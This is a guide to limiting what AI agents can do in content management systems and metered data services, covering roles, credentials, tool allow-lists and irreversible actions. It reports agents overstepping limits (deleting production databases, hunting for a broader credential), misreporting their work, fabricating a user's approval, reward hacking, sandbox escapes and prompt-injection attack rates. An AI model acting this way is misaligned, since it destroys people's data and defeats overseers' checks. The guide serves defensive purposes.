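# Guardrails for an AI agent that can edit a content management system or spend a metered query allowance

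## How an agent edits a website and uses up a query allowance

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools in a loop, with a person approving some steps or none. Organisations now connect agents to the content management system (CMS), the software they use to store, edit and publish a website's text, images and settings. They also connect agents to paid data services with a query allowance, which is a fixed number of queries per period, usually a month. An agent with access to both can look up what customers search for and rewrite a page accordingly. It can also put a wrong price on a live page, or use up a whole team's queries for the month in a day. Guardrails are the limits on an agent's access and the checks on its work that keep such mistakes small and, where possible, reversible.

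An agent often connects to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing the tools a service offers and how to call them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). To give agents access, a CMS maker runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools and carries out requests. Each request an agent sends to outside software, such as "create entry" or "run query", is a tool call.

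### How common this access has become

WordPress.com, Automattic's hosted website platform, opened its sites to agents in October 2025 with read-only access. On 20 March 2026 it added 19 write operations across six content types: posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) described the release as the step the platform had been building towards. The release covered only paid plans, and site owners had to switch on the operations they wanted. *Free WordPress MCP on WordPress.com for ChatGPT and Claude* (Peduzzi, 2026) announced that the connection would come with every plan, including the free one, from November 2026. The company also promotes the kind of work used in the example below. *Connect Your AI to WordPress.com* (Huber, 2026) recommended that site owners use the connection to refresh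 existing content, among other uses.

Other CMS makers opened their products to agents in the same year. Contentful, whose customers are mostly larger companies, made its hosted MCP server generally available on 21 July (*Remote MCP is now generally available*, 2026). Strapi, a CMS that customers can run on their own machines, followed within days, according to TIC's en la Web's *Strapi y Contentful ya tienen MCP nativo* (2026). Adobe's *Using MCP with AEM as a Cloud Service* describes a server for Experience Manager with tools to create, update, delete and publish pages. In September, Storyblok built agents into the CMS itself. Customers can schedule these agents to run automatically, according to Gilbane's *Storyblok introduces Storyblok Agents* (2026). There may be nobody present to approve what an agent does during a scheduled run.

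How much agents write is harder to establish. *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action* (2026) reports that WordPress.com users publish 70 million new posts a month, by the company's own count. PPC Land reported that thousands of users connected an AI tool during the read-only months. That was before agents could write and well before free plans were included, so that number of users is a poor guide to current use.

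### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, a retailer's website has 3,000 published entries. An entry is one item of content in a CMS, such as an article or a product page. The retailer also subscribes to a keyword-data service, which reports how often people type a given phrase into a search engine. Its plan allows 20,000 queries a month. An editor asks the agent to refresh the page for the retailer's waterproof trail shoe.

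The program that runs the agent sends this sentence to the language model, along with a list of the available tools that gives each one's name, description and expected inputs. The model replies with text that can include a tool call, in this case a call to fetch the entry for the trail shoe. The model has no direct contact with the website, so the program forwards the call to the CMS with a credential, the secret key or login that a service accepts as proof of who is calling.

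The CMS then checks whether the call is allowed. Contentful's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes three conditions that every tool call must meet on the company's hosted server. The user's account must have permission for the action, the session must cover that part of the content, and an administrator must have enabled the tool there. If the call passes, the server returns the entry. The program adds the entry's text to what the model has already read, and the model produces its next call.

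That call goes to the keyword-data service, with a different credential and a query about "waterproof trail shoes". The service returns its figures and adds the query to the retailer's monthly count. If the figures aren't enough, the model may try "trail running shoes wet weather", then four more phrases, and the service counts each one. Eventually the model writes a new product description and calls the tool that updates the entry. The CMS checks the credential again and saves the text. Depending on the CMS, shoppers may see the new text at once or only after a further call to publish it.

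The editor asked for one refreshed page, and the model decided as the loop ran how many queries to make and which entries to open. Both can differ between runs of the same request.

### The life of an entry

CMS products use different terms, but the four states in Contentful's *Determine the state of entries and assets* are a reasonable guide. A draft is not on the public site. A published entry is live, and nobody has edited it since it was published. A changed entry is live but has newer edits, and visitors still see the last published version until someone publishes again. An archived entry is off the site and can't be edited, but the CMS still stores it.

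Contentful distinguishes these states by comparing version numbers. Each entry has a current version number, and a live entry also has a record of the version at which someone published it. Publishing adds one to the current number, so an entry is unmodified when its current number is exactly one higher than its published number. If the gap is two or more, the entry has pending changes. For example, a page published at version 7 is then at version 8, and an agent's first edit moves it to version 9 and into the changed state.

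All 3,000 of the retailer's entries are already live, so the changed state matters more to it than the draft state. On WordPress.com, new posts start as drafts, but an edit to a published post is visible to visitors immediately, and the protection is a warning before the edit. Sanity, another hosted CMS, saves its editing tool's changes to a draft or a planned release, never directly to published content. Refreshing existing pages safely requires the agent's edits to stay in draft, because a rule that new content starts as a draft doesn't cover pages that are already published.

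Many CMSs also keep earlier versions of an entry, so an editor can restore the old text. Deletion is harder to undo, and the rules vary by product and type of content. WordPress.com keeps deleted posts, pages, comments and media in a trash folder for 30 days but deletes categories and tags permanently. In Contentful, deleting an entry cannot be undone, and Contentful's *Entry editor sidebar overview* advises customers to archive instead. Strapi's tool for deleting media files removes them and all their thumbnails from storage, and it cannot detect whether a page still uses the file, according to Strapi's *MCP server*.

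### How a metered service counts

A metered service records what each customer uses and compares the total with the allowance. Per-call counting adds one to the total for every request, whatever it returns. Per-row counting adds one for each row returned, so a request that returns 50 related phrases adds 50. With per-unit counting, the supplier sets how many units each kind of request uses, so a simple lookup might use one unit and a five-year history ten.

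The retailer uses a service that counts usage per call. Its editors give the agent 15 tasks on each of 22 working days. Products usually have variants with their own pages, so an average task changes 8 entries and takes 40 queries.

| | Per task | Per day | Per month | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 40 | 600 | 13,200 | 20,000 |
| Entry changes | 8 | 120 | 2,640 | 3,000 entries on the site |

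On these figures, the agent uses about two thirds of the allowance and leaves 6,800 queries for everyone else. It would alter 88% of the website in a month if it never edited the same entry twice. The allowance would run out much sooner if the service counted rows instead of queries. If each query returned 50 rows, one task would use 2,000 rows, and an allowance of 20,000 would run out after ten tasks, on the first working day.

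Some suppliers charge even for requests that return nothing. If a connection drops, the service may already have processed and counted the request, so an agent that retries can be charged twice for one answer.

When the allowance runs out, a supplier either refuses further calls until the next period or keeps answering and bills for the excess. Refusing calls caps the cost but cuts off every colleague who shares the subscription. If the supplier bills for the excess, everyone can keep working, but the cost has no limit unless somebody has set one. The contract or an account setting usually determines which applies, and this is worth checking before an agent receives the credential.

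The keyword service is probably not the only metered service the agent uses. Suppliers of language models usually bill by the model token, a short piece of text. A hosted CMS may also meter usage. Sanity, for example, meters requests, documents and stored files, and offers agents a tool that reports the totals for a billing period but does not block further use.

### Instructions and enforced controls

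To keep the retailer's agent from publishing, the editor can write "do not publish anything" in the request. This is an instruction, and it works only if the agent follows it. An administrator can instead give the agent a credential that does not permit publishing. This is an enforced control, because the CMS refuses any publishing call the agent sends.

An instruction works only as long as the model follows it, and the model reads it alongside everything else in the task, including the text of web pages and entries. If the agent mistakes some of that text for instructions and follows it, this is called prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a model that followed the rule in 999 of every 1,000 changes would still break it two or three times over the retailer's 2,640 monthly changes.

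Enforced controls do not depend on what the model has read. If an administrator has disabled a tool on Contentful's hosted server, the server rejects calls to it, even when the agent's program bypasses the tool list and calls it directly. Strapi hides the tools that a credential does not cover, then checks permissions again on each request. Dubey (2026), who has run agents on customers' WordPress sites, writes in *AI Agents on Client Sites* that "the safety does not come from the prompt". Dubey also counts a written brief among the protections, but a brief is text too, so it binds the agent only where the credential or the tools enforce the same limits.

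WordPress.com promised at release that users would confirm every change. In the procedure that The Next Web described, the agent itself announces what it is about to do and asks for permission. The current listing for the connector, Anthropic's *WordPress*, lets the owner choose whether the agent asks before every change or goes ahead on its own. PPC Land therefore overstated the protection when it concluded that approval was built in "at the protocol level" and that the agent could not act autonomously. Contentful recommends that customers turn on human confirmation in the client, the program on the user's side that runs the agent. A client that holds back a call until someone clicks "approve" enforces confirmation only for calls that pass through it, so anyone who connects a different program with the same credential bypasses that check.

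Instructions are still useful because no permission setting can express "keep the friendly tone" or "start with the winter range", and a credential that allows edits to product pages allows both good and bad ones. But to prevent anything it could not tolerate even once, the retailer needs a control that works whatever the model outputs.

### What can be taken back

Restoring an old version of a product page takes a few clicks if the CMS kept one, but it does not undo what happened while the wrong text was live. Customers may have ordered at the wrong price, and search engines may have stored a copy. If a colleague corrected the same page after the agent's edit, restoring the old version also erases the colleague's work. And somebody has to notice the error first, which is far from certain when 120 changes go through each day and most are fine.

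A retailer cannot undo a spent query. Once the supplier has run and counted it, the retailer can only buy more or wait for the next period, unless the supplier gives a goodwill refund. The loss is at least easy to measure, since the meter counts every query, and it does not spread to customers. But a limit on queries has to act before the call goes out, whereas the retailer can restore content after an edit, as long as it kept the old text and knows which entries the agent changed.

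## Listing what the agent could damage or waste

The retailer can't choose controls until somebody has listed what the agent could do. The list should start with the actions the agent's credential permits, because a typical CMS login allows far more than refreshing product pages requires. A client can request the list of tools when it connects to an MCP server, so a first draft takes minutes. Each tool gets a row, which should describe the widest call the tool accepts. For example, if an update tool takes a list of entries, one call might change 500 pages. The list should be reviewed whenever the supplier adds tools, as WordPress.com did in March 2026.

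### Four questions about each action

Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists questions to ask before deploying an agent, including what damage its permissions allow, whether each action can be undone, and how anyone would detect the damage. For a CMS and a metered service, four questions cover most of the risks.

Testing on a spare page is a better way to find out whether someone can undo an action than relying on the documentation or the agent. Vanlightly describes an incident in which an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a customer's production database and then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered the data.

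The damage one call can do depends partly on how many readers or entries it affects. A new product description affects visitors to one page, but a new size chart affects every page that displays it.

It helps to estimate how soon someone would notice each kind of damage. If the home page disappears, people will call within minutes, but a wrong washing instruction can go unnoticed for a year.

What does a mistake cost? The answer should include staff time for repairs, money lost on orders and, for the keyword service, queries.

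The table below lists the answers to these questions for the retailer, assuming its CMS publishes edits to live pages immediately, keeps old versions of text but not of image files, and deletes permanently. CMS products differ on all three points, so anyone making a real inventory has to check them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach of one call | How soon would anyone notice? | Cost of a mistake |
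|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an entry | Yes | No readers until someone publishes it | At review | A few minutes of an editor's time |
| Edit a description on a live entry | Yes, from the old version | One page and its visitors | Days or weeks | Lost sales, returns |
| Edit a price or legal text on a live entry | The text yes, the orders no | One page, plus feeds | At the first odd order or complaint | The price difference on every order, or a legal claim |
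| Publish | Partly, since copies remain elsewhere | One page, or many with a bulk tool | Hours to weeks | Depends on what the entry contains |
| Delete an entry | No | The page and every page that refers to it | Days or weeks | Rewriting, lost search traffic |
| Change a content type (the template that sets which fields an entry has) | The template yes, the lost field contents perhaps not | Every product page | Minutes if pages break, weeks if one field disappears | Developer time, lost sales across the site |
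| Replace an image file | No | Every page that uses the file | Days | A new photograph |
| Run a query | No | No readers, but every colleague on the subscription | When somebody checks the meter, or when calls start to fail | One of 20,000 queries |

Editing has two rows because the answers depend on which field the agent edits. *MCP for content management*, a guide from the CMS vendor Uniform, makes a similar distinction. It would let agents draft, tag and generate variants on their own, but would require human approval for publishing, deletion and changes to legal or pricing content. The guide also treats reading as low-risk, but the retailer should be more careful, because reading uses up the keyword service's allowance and exposes the agent to prompt injection.

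### Harms particular to published content

A wrong price costs money on each order. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and lists a €129 shoe at €12.90, the retailer loses €4,644 on 40 overnight orders unless it can cancel them, which depends on local law and the shop's terms. Legal text is harder to spot because it also appears outside the terms and conditions, such as in a guarantee, a safety warning or a claim about the material on a product page. If more people search for "waterproof" than for "water-resistant", an agent that rewrites pages to match keyword figures may well call a shoe waterproof when it isn't.

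Entries also refer to one another. The trail shoe's entry stores its size chart's identifier rather than the chart itself, and the website fetches the chart when it builds the page. If the agent deletes a chart that 400 pages share, all 400 lose it. Their entries haven't changed, so the version histories don't record the deletion, and restoring an old version of an entry doesn't bring the chart back. Changing a page's web address similarly breaks links to it from other sites and old newsletters.

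A person who edits eight pages by hand tends to make scattered mistakes. An agent that misreads a supplier's sheet at the start of a task is likely to repeat the error on all eight variants of the shoe, so an editor won't find it by comparing the pages. At 120 changes a day, one misunderstood standing instruction could affect 120 pages before the next morning.

Other systems copy the pages too. A product feed is a file of prices and descriptions that shopping sites fetch on a schedule, often several times a day. Newsletters reuse product text, and nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Search engines keep their own copy until their next visit. Restoring the old text corrects the website but not these copies. It therefore helps to compare how soon someone would notice a mistake with how soon the next copy goes out. If shopping sites fetch the feed at 6 a.m. and the editors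 start at 9, a wrong price from an overnight run reaches those sites before an editor can catch it.

### Mistaken guesses and leaked credentials

The main causes of these harms are mistaken guesses, stolen or leaked credentials, prompt injection, and an agent going beyond its task in order to finish it.

Agents guess when a tool's answer is missing or ambiguous, and later steps build on the guess. Vanlightly recounts how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Moving the files to the nonexistent folder destroyed them one by one. The agent then found the original folder empty and reported that this stage was complete.

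In a CMS, a search for "trail shoe" may return both this year's model and last year's, and the agent may edit the wrong one. If a call to create an entry times out, the agent may retry it and create the entry twice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions a few cases in which the model replaced the address of an internal resource with a similar one that had the wrong ending. On a product page, that mistake would produce a dead link or a link to a stranger's site.

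Anyone who steals the credential bypasses the editor's instructions and the client's confirmation prompt. Credentials leak through shared configuration files, chat messages and logs, and sometimes through software faults, such as the flaw that exposed one to outsiders in the WordPress plugin AI Engine. The thief can do everything the credential permits, including actions the agent has never used, which is the main reason to build the inventory from permissions. A thief is likely to add spam pages or hidden links to other sites, and the CMS would record them as the agent's work. With the keyword credential, a script sending ten queries a second would use up all 20,000 in about 33 minutes, if the supplier allowed that speed.

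### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works only if an outsider's text reaches the agent, which can happen in several ways in a retailer's CMS. Shoppers write comments and reviews, and freelancers and suppliers submit drafts. Editors import documents, such as a manufacturer's specification sheet, that can contain text a person wouldn't see on the page. If the agent searches the web, it also reads whatever pages the search returns. These routes belong in the inventory next to the tools, because an agent that never reads comments, for example, can't pick up instructions from one.

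Published attack success rates run from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model and the test. In one large public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In the scenarios closest to CMS work, participants planted attack text in fields such as a review or a message. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

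Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. But the percentages also count every exploratory try as a failure. Participants submitted only about 68,000 attempts for judging, and 8,648 of those succeeded, or nearly 13%. The rates per attempt therefore don't reliably show what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

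Attackers can also try more than once, for instance by leaving fifteen reviews. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan test with stronger attacks, which succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Newer models do better. Gray Swan later built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic reports that attacks in this benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 on one attempt 0.1% of the time and within fifteen attempts 1.0% of the time, and never in the tool-calling scenarios. The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

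The most recent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, fifteen attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself. A retailer that picks one of them to save money needs tighter controls around it.

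A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker adapts. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 coding scenarios in the test, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the rate fell to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the run without probes, every success was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's safety filters had diverted the request to it. A customer may not know which model is reading a given page.

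Few real attackers get 200 tries at a set-up they have trained on, and coding is a different task from content editing. But Anthropic published no adaptive test for agents that call tools like a CMS's, so the zero rate for tool calling covers only known attacks. The choice of model matters, since the best and worst in the December tracker differed fortyfold. However, a malicious review stays on the site, and the agent may read it at every refresh. None of these rates is low enough to rely on for an action that the retailer couldn't tolerate even once.

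### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent can also overstep with no outsider involved. Suppose the CMS won't save the trail shoe's page because a required field, the country of manufacture, is empty. The agent could stop and report the empty field. It could also invent a country, or make the field optional for every product, and then report that it has refreshed the page.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An approval step doesn't protect against an agent that can supply the approval itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved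 some deception as well as overreach. The catalogue doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't show how often such incidents occur.

Gray Swan's tracker gives rates for what researchers call reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, across 25 scenarios. At the high end, iAfrica reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is related to ignoring an instruction such as "do not publish", but the tracker doesn't measure that directly, and it covers few scenarios. Another test also gives quite different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, while Gray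 Swan has the same model at 4.1%.

Two other sources come closer to measuring instruction-breaking, though neither involves a CMS. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Anthropic tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 across more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it, so ordinary work should produce lower rates. But Mythos 5.2 also said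 more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

All these rates are per opportunity to cheat, and most tasks don't offer one. The retailer's agent does 330 tasks a month. If one task in 20 had a tempting shortcut, the agent would have about 16 opportunities a month. At a rate of 4.1%, it would cheat about twice in three months, and at 62.8%, about ten times a month.

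Removing a shortcut works better than hoping the agent ignores it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 88% without reducing task success. Models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder ones, so a clean trial on a few easy pages is weak evidence that an agent will behave well on harder work. In the empty-field example, the equivalent change is withholding the tool that edits content types. The agent could still fill the field with a made-up country, which only a check of the text would catch.

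### Ranking the retailer's actions

The ranking below goes by how much lasting harm one call can do, and by whether refreshing product pages requires the action at all.

1. Change a content type. One call affects every product page, and the task never requires it.
2. Delete an entry. The loss is permanent on this CMS and can break hundreds of other pages. An editor can take a page offline instead.
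3. Edit a price or legal text. The agent can report a suspected error to an editor.
4. Replace an image file. The agent can upload a new file next to the old one and suggest the swap.
5. Publish. An editor can take a page down again, but not the copies.
6. Edit a description on a live entry. This is the job itself.
7. Run a query. One call is trivial, and a thousand are not.
8. Create an entry. Nobody outside the company sees it until someone publishes it.

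The agent should not have the first four at all. Publishing is a harder decision, but the retailer should leave it to the editors, at least at first. An agent that could publish would save them a lot of clicking, but it would also make every other mistake public. If the CMS shows edits to live pages at once, the retailer also needs a way to hold back the agent's edits. The agent needs queries to do its work, but they should be limited, because one agent stuck in a loop could use up the 6,800 queries a month that others depend on.

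## Choosing the agent's account, role and tools

The ranking leaves the agent with four jobs: reading pages, creating entries, editing product descriptions and running queries. An administrator has to make the CMS block everything else, a principle called least privilege. The administrator first sets up an account and a role, then configures which parts of the site the agent can reach, its tools and its credential. The last step is to test that the CMS blocks forbidden calls, because a setting can look right on the screen and still let one through.

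### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can act as the person using it or have its own account. Commercetools, which makes online-shop software, offers both options. By default, agents connect with a credential made for software and can use every tool the administrator has configured (commercetools, 2026). In the other mode, each user signs in, and the agent can use only the configured tools that the user's permissions allow.

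An agent that acts as the user takes less work to set up. One plugin listed by Craft CMS gives the agent the same permissions as the person who connects it, so there are no extra accounts or keys to manage. A freelancer who can't edit the returns policy can't get the agent to do it either. When an employee leaves and the company closes their account, the agent's access ends too.

But the retailer's editors publish, delete and change prices as part of their jobs, and an agent acting as an editor could do the same. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account with minimal rights. An administrator can suspend that account without locking out a colleague, and scheduled runs don't depend on anybody's login.

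The retailer should create a dedicated account for the agent, since none of its editors has a role weak enough. Anyone who can give the agent a task can use that account's rights, so the account should have no right that the least trusted of those people lacks. If the agent needs more rights than that, it has to act as the user who gave it the task, and also be limited to a short list of tools.

On servers where people sign in through a browser, an editor who is already logged in may accidentally connect the wrong account. Sanity has a tool that returns the name and email address of the active account, and it is worth calling before the first task.

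### The weakest role that can do the job

Contentful's *Space roles* describes five preset roles. An Administrator can manage almost everything, and an Editor can publish, archive and delete. An Author can create and edit all content but not publish it. A Translator can edit content in one language. A Freelancer can create content but can edit or delete only its own.

The Author role is the best fit for the retailer's agent, and it comes with every plan. The Freelancer role seems to have fewer permissions, but it couldn't refresh 3,000 pages that other people wrote, and only Premium customers can use it. The description of the Author role doesn't mention deletion, so the retailer should test whether the role allows it.

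An Author can still edit prices and legal text. Preventing this requires a custom role, which Contentful also sells only with its Premium plan. According to Contentful's *Create a custom role*, a new role denies every action until the administrator allows it. Contentful's *Content permissions* explains that the rules can apply to particular entries, content types, fields, tags and languages. If the administrator allowed the agent to edit only the description field of product pages, it could not change the price field.

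On a cheaper plan, no preset role would let the agent edit descriptions on existing pages without also letting it edit prices. The retailer could store prices in its shop software and have the website fetch them from there. Otherwise, only a reviewer could stop the agent from publishing a wrong price.

If an account has its own role and belongs to a team with another role, Contentful grants it the permissions of both. A colleague could therefore give the agent the right to publish without meaning to, by adding its account to a team of Editors. The agent's account should not belong to any team.

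An agent that acts as its user needs no new role, and its permissions change with the user's when the user changes jobs. But the administrator can't remove permissions from the agent's role without also removing them from the user's.

### Sites, environments, content types and languages

The next step is to restrict where the role applies. In Contentful, a space holds the content of one or more websites, and an environment is a separate version of that content, such as one for testing. A dedicated account can belong to a single space, whereas an agent acting as an editor who works on four brands' sites could reach all four. Contentful's hosted server asks the user at sign-in to pick which spaces and environments the agent can reach, but a user in a hurry may pick them all.

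If the agent's Contentful account has one role for editing the test environment and another for reading the live environment, the agent might be able to edit the live site. This is because Contentful, by default, combines the environments and content rules from all of a user's roles. An administrator can turn on a setting, described in Contentful's *Granular environment permissions*, that determines access separately for each environment. Giving the account only one role also avoids the problem.

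Some CMS makers put these limits on the credential instead of the account. Until 2026, every personal credential for Storyblok's management interface could read and change every space its owner had. Storyblok's *Legacy unscoped Personal Access Tokens Sunset on December 7, 2026* gives the example of a credential that was made to publish articles in one space but could also delete components in every other. Since 29 May, anyone creating a credential has had to choose its scopes. These include separate levels for reading, writing and publishing, according to Storyblok's *Scoped Personal Access Tokens*.

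The form still preselects all spaces and offers full permissions. Storyblok revokes the old credentials on 7 December, and an agent that depends on one stops working that day. Someone replacing the credential in a hurry may well pick the broadest option, so it is better to replace it before then.

Strapi allows finer limits than most content management systems. A credential can permit reading in English and French but creating only in English, and can expose some fields of a content type while hiding others. It can also set conditions, such as allowing updates only to entries the account owns.

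### Tools on Contentful's hosted server

Scalekit, which sells connections between agents and business software, counts 81 tools for Contentful and classes 31 as writing and 16 as destructive. Some of Contentful's tools can delete a whole environment, a language, or a field from a content type. The table of tools in Contentful's documentation is incomplete. It omits append_entry_field, which is listed in Anthropic's *Contentful MCP*, the directory page for the Claude connector, so the administrator should take the list from the server itself.

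On Contentful's hosted server, an administrator sets an allow-list of tools for each environment, and it applies to everyone who connects to that environment through the server. If the retailer's editors want to publish through their own AI assistants, the administrator has to allow publishing for every connection, including the agent's, and then only the agent's role prevents it from publishing. Developers who want to change content types through an agent should do so in a test environment, where the allow-list can be longer.

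Contentful's own pages differ on how finely an administrator can set the allow-list. According to the documentation, the administrator selects categories such as entries or assets (images and other files) and sets each to read-only or read/write. If so, an agent that can edit entries can also publish and delete them, as far as its role permits. According to the app's page in Contentful's marketplace, the administrator can switch individual tools on or off, and Anthropic's directory page has the same wording.

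*Set up the Contentful MCP server*, a guide from MintMCP, a company that connects users to MCP servers, describes the settings screen as a grid with a row for each kind of content and a column for each action, such as read, edit, create, delete, publish and archive. The guide is the best evidence available because it goes through the installation click by click. With this grid, an administrator can allow editing without allowing publishing or deletion. However, one box may cover several tools. For example, "delete" in the row for content types could let the agent delete a single field as well as a whole type.

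For the retailer, the grid would look like this:

| | Read | Create | Edit | Publish | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | On | On | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Images and files | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Content types | On | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Everything else | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |

MintMCP notes that the server needs some boxes ticked to work, so a few of the "off" cells may have to change. If the only setting is a read/write switch, the administrator has to rely on the agent's role to block publishing and deletion. Contentful recommends starting with read-only work and adding tools as confidence grows. For the first two weeks, the retailer could have the agent do nothing but list pages that need refreshing.

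### Contentful's local server

Contentful also publishes an MCP server that customers run on their own machines, which suits scripts and scheduled jobs where nobody is present to sign in. This version uses a personal credential instead of the allow-list and can do whatever that credential permits.

According to Contentful's *Access tokens*, a Contentful credential has all the access rights of the account that created it, and its creator can choose only between read-only and read-and-write. If an administrator creates the credential from their own account, the agent gets the administrator's access rights. The safe way is to create it while logged in to the agent's account.

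The space and environment set in the configuration are defaults, not limits. Every tool call includes its own space and environment, which can differ from the configured ones. Entering the test environment in the configuration therefore doesn't protect the live site, because a call that names the live environment would still go through if the account has access to it.

A newer setting closes part of this gap. According to a copy of the project's instructions in Glama's *Contentful MCP Server*, an administrator can list protected environments, and the local server then refuses to write or delete in them. The setting is off by default and case-sensitive, so listing "Master" doesn't protect "master". Because it blocks all writing there, it can't be used for an agent that has to edit pages in the live environment, but it would suit a second agent that only checks pages for errors.

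The block applies only within the local server, so an agent that can run commands on the same machine could read the credential from the configuration file and call Contentful directly. The instructions recommend using the setting in addition to role-based permissions.

### How other systems compare

Hygraph, another hosted CMS, leaves deletion out of its MCP server entirely. The table compares it with the products above.

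| Product | Whom the agent acts as | What limits its tools | Publishing and deleting through MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentful, hosted | The signed-in account | The account's role and the environment's allow-list | Both, unless the role or the list withholds them |
| Contentful, local | The credential's owner | The owner's role | Both, if the role permits them |
| Strapi | A credential made for the agent | The credential's permissions | Both, with separate permissions for entries |
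| Sanity | The signed-in user, or a credential with a role | The role | Publishing, unpublishing and discarding drafts |
| Hygraph | A credential | The credential's type | Publishing only |

Strapi generates its tools from the credential's permissions, so an administrator doesn't have to maintain a separate list of tools. In the media library, however, the same permission covers correcting an image's caption and deleting image files. An administrator who lets the agent improve captions therefore also lets it permanently delete up to 100 files in one call. The tool does a trial run by default, but the agent can request real deletion.

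Hygraph's approach prevents the worst mistakes without any configuration. The agent can still empty a field or publish a wrong price, and it can't unpublish what it has published. Some Hygraph credentials also allow changes to content types, which the retailer ranked as the most harmful action. A credential for content work allows publishing but not changes to content types.

An agent that connects to Sanity through a user's sign-in gets all of that user's permissions. One tool can switch a whole dataset from private to public, which lets anyone read it without logging in. The retailer's agent should therefore use a credential with a narrow role. For some programs, Sanity's setup command instead creates a credential tied to the developer who runs it and saves it in a configuration file.

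Switching off a delete tool achieves little if a general-purpose tool can run the same command. Sanity's server includes a tool that runs a limited set of command-line instructions. WordPress VIP, Automattic's hosting service for large sites, hides tools that a user isn't permitted to use, but always shows one that runs custom queries and changes. The account's permissions therefore have to block any command the agent shouldn't run, whichever tool sends it.

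Default settings also vary. Strapi's server is off until a developer enables it, and an administrator enables each commercetools tool separately, according to *Managed MCP Servers*, from commercetools. Adobe listed a read-only and a read/write content server that were both on by default, though it now directs customers to a newer one. MCP plugins for self-hosted WordPress sites come from many different developers, so the administrator has to check each plugin's tool list before connecting an agent. If every tool is on by default, the first step is to turn them all off.

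The Silverstripe CMS module *silverstripe-cms-mcp*, by icecaster, ties each credential to one CMS user and uses an allow-list to determine which kinds of content an agent can reach. User accounts, groups and permissions are the most sensitive records, and the module rightly keeps them closed even if a developer widens the list. It has a tool for publishing but none for deleting.

### A credential for domains that could delete a database

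PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, and searched for a credential that would allow the deletion.

The agent found a credential in an unrelated file. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains that the company had created the credential to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. A single call deleted the volume holding the live database, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

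The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, such a statement is generated text, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

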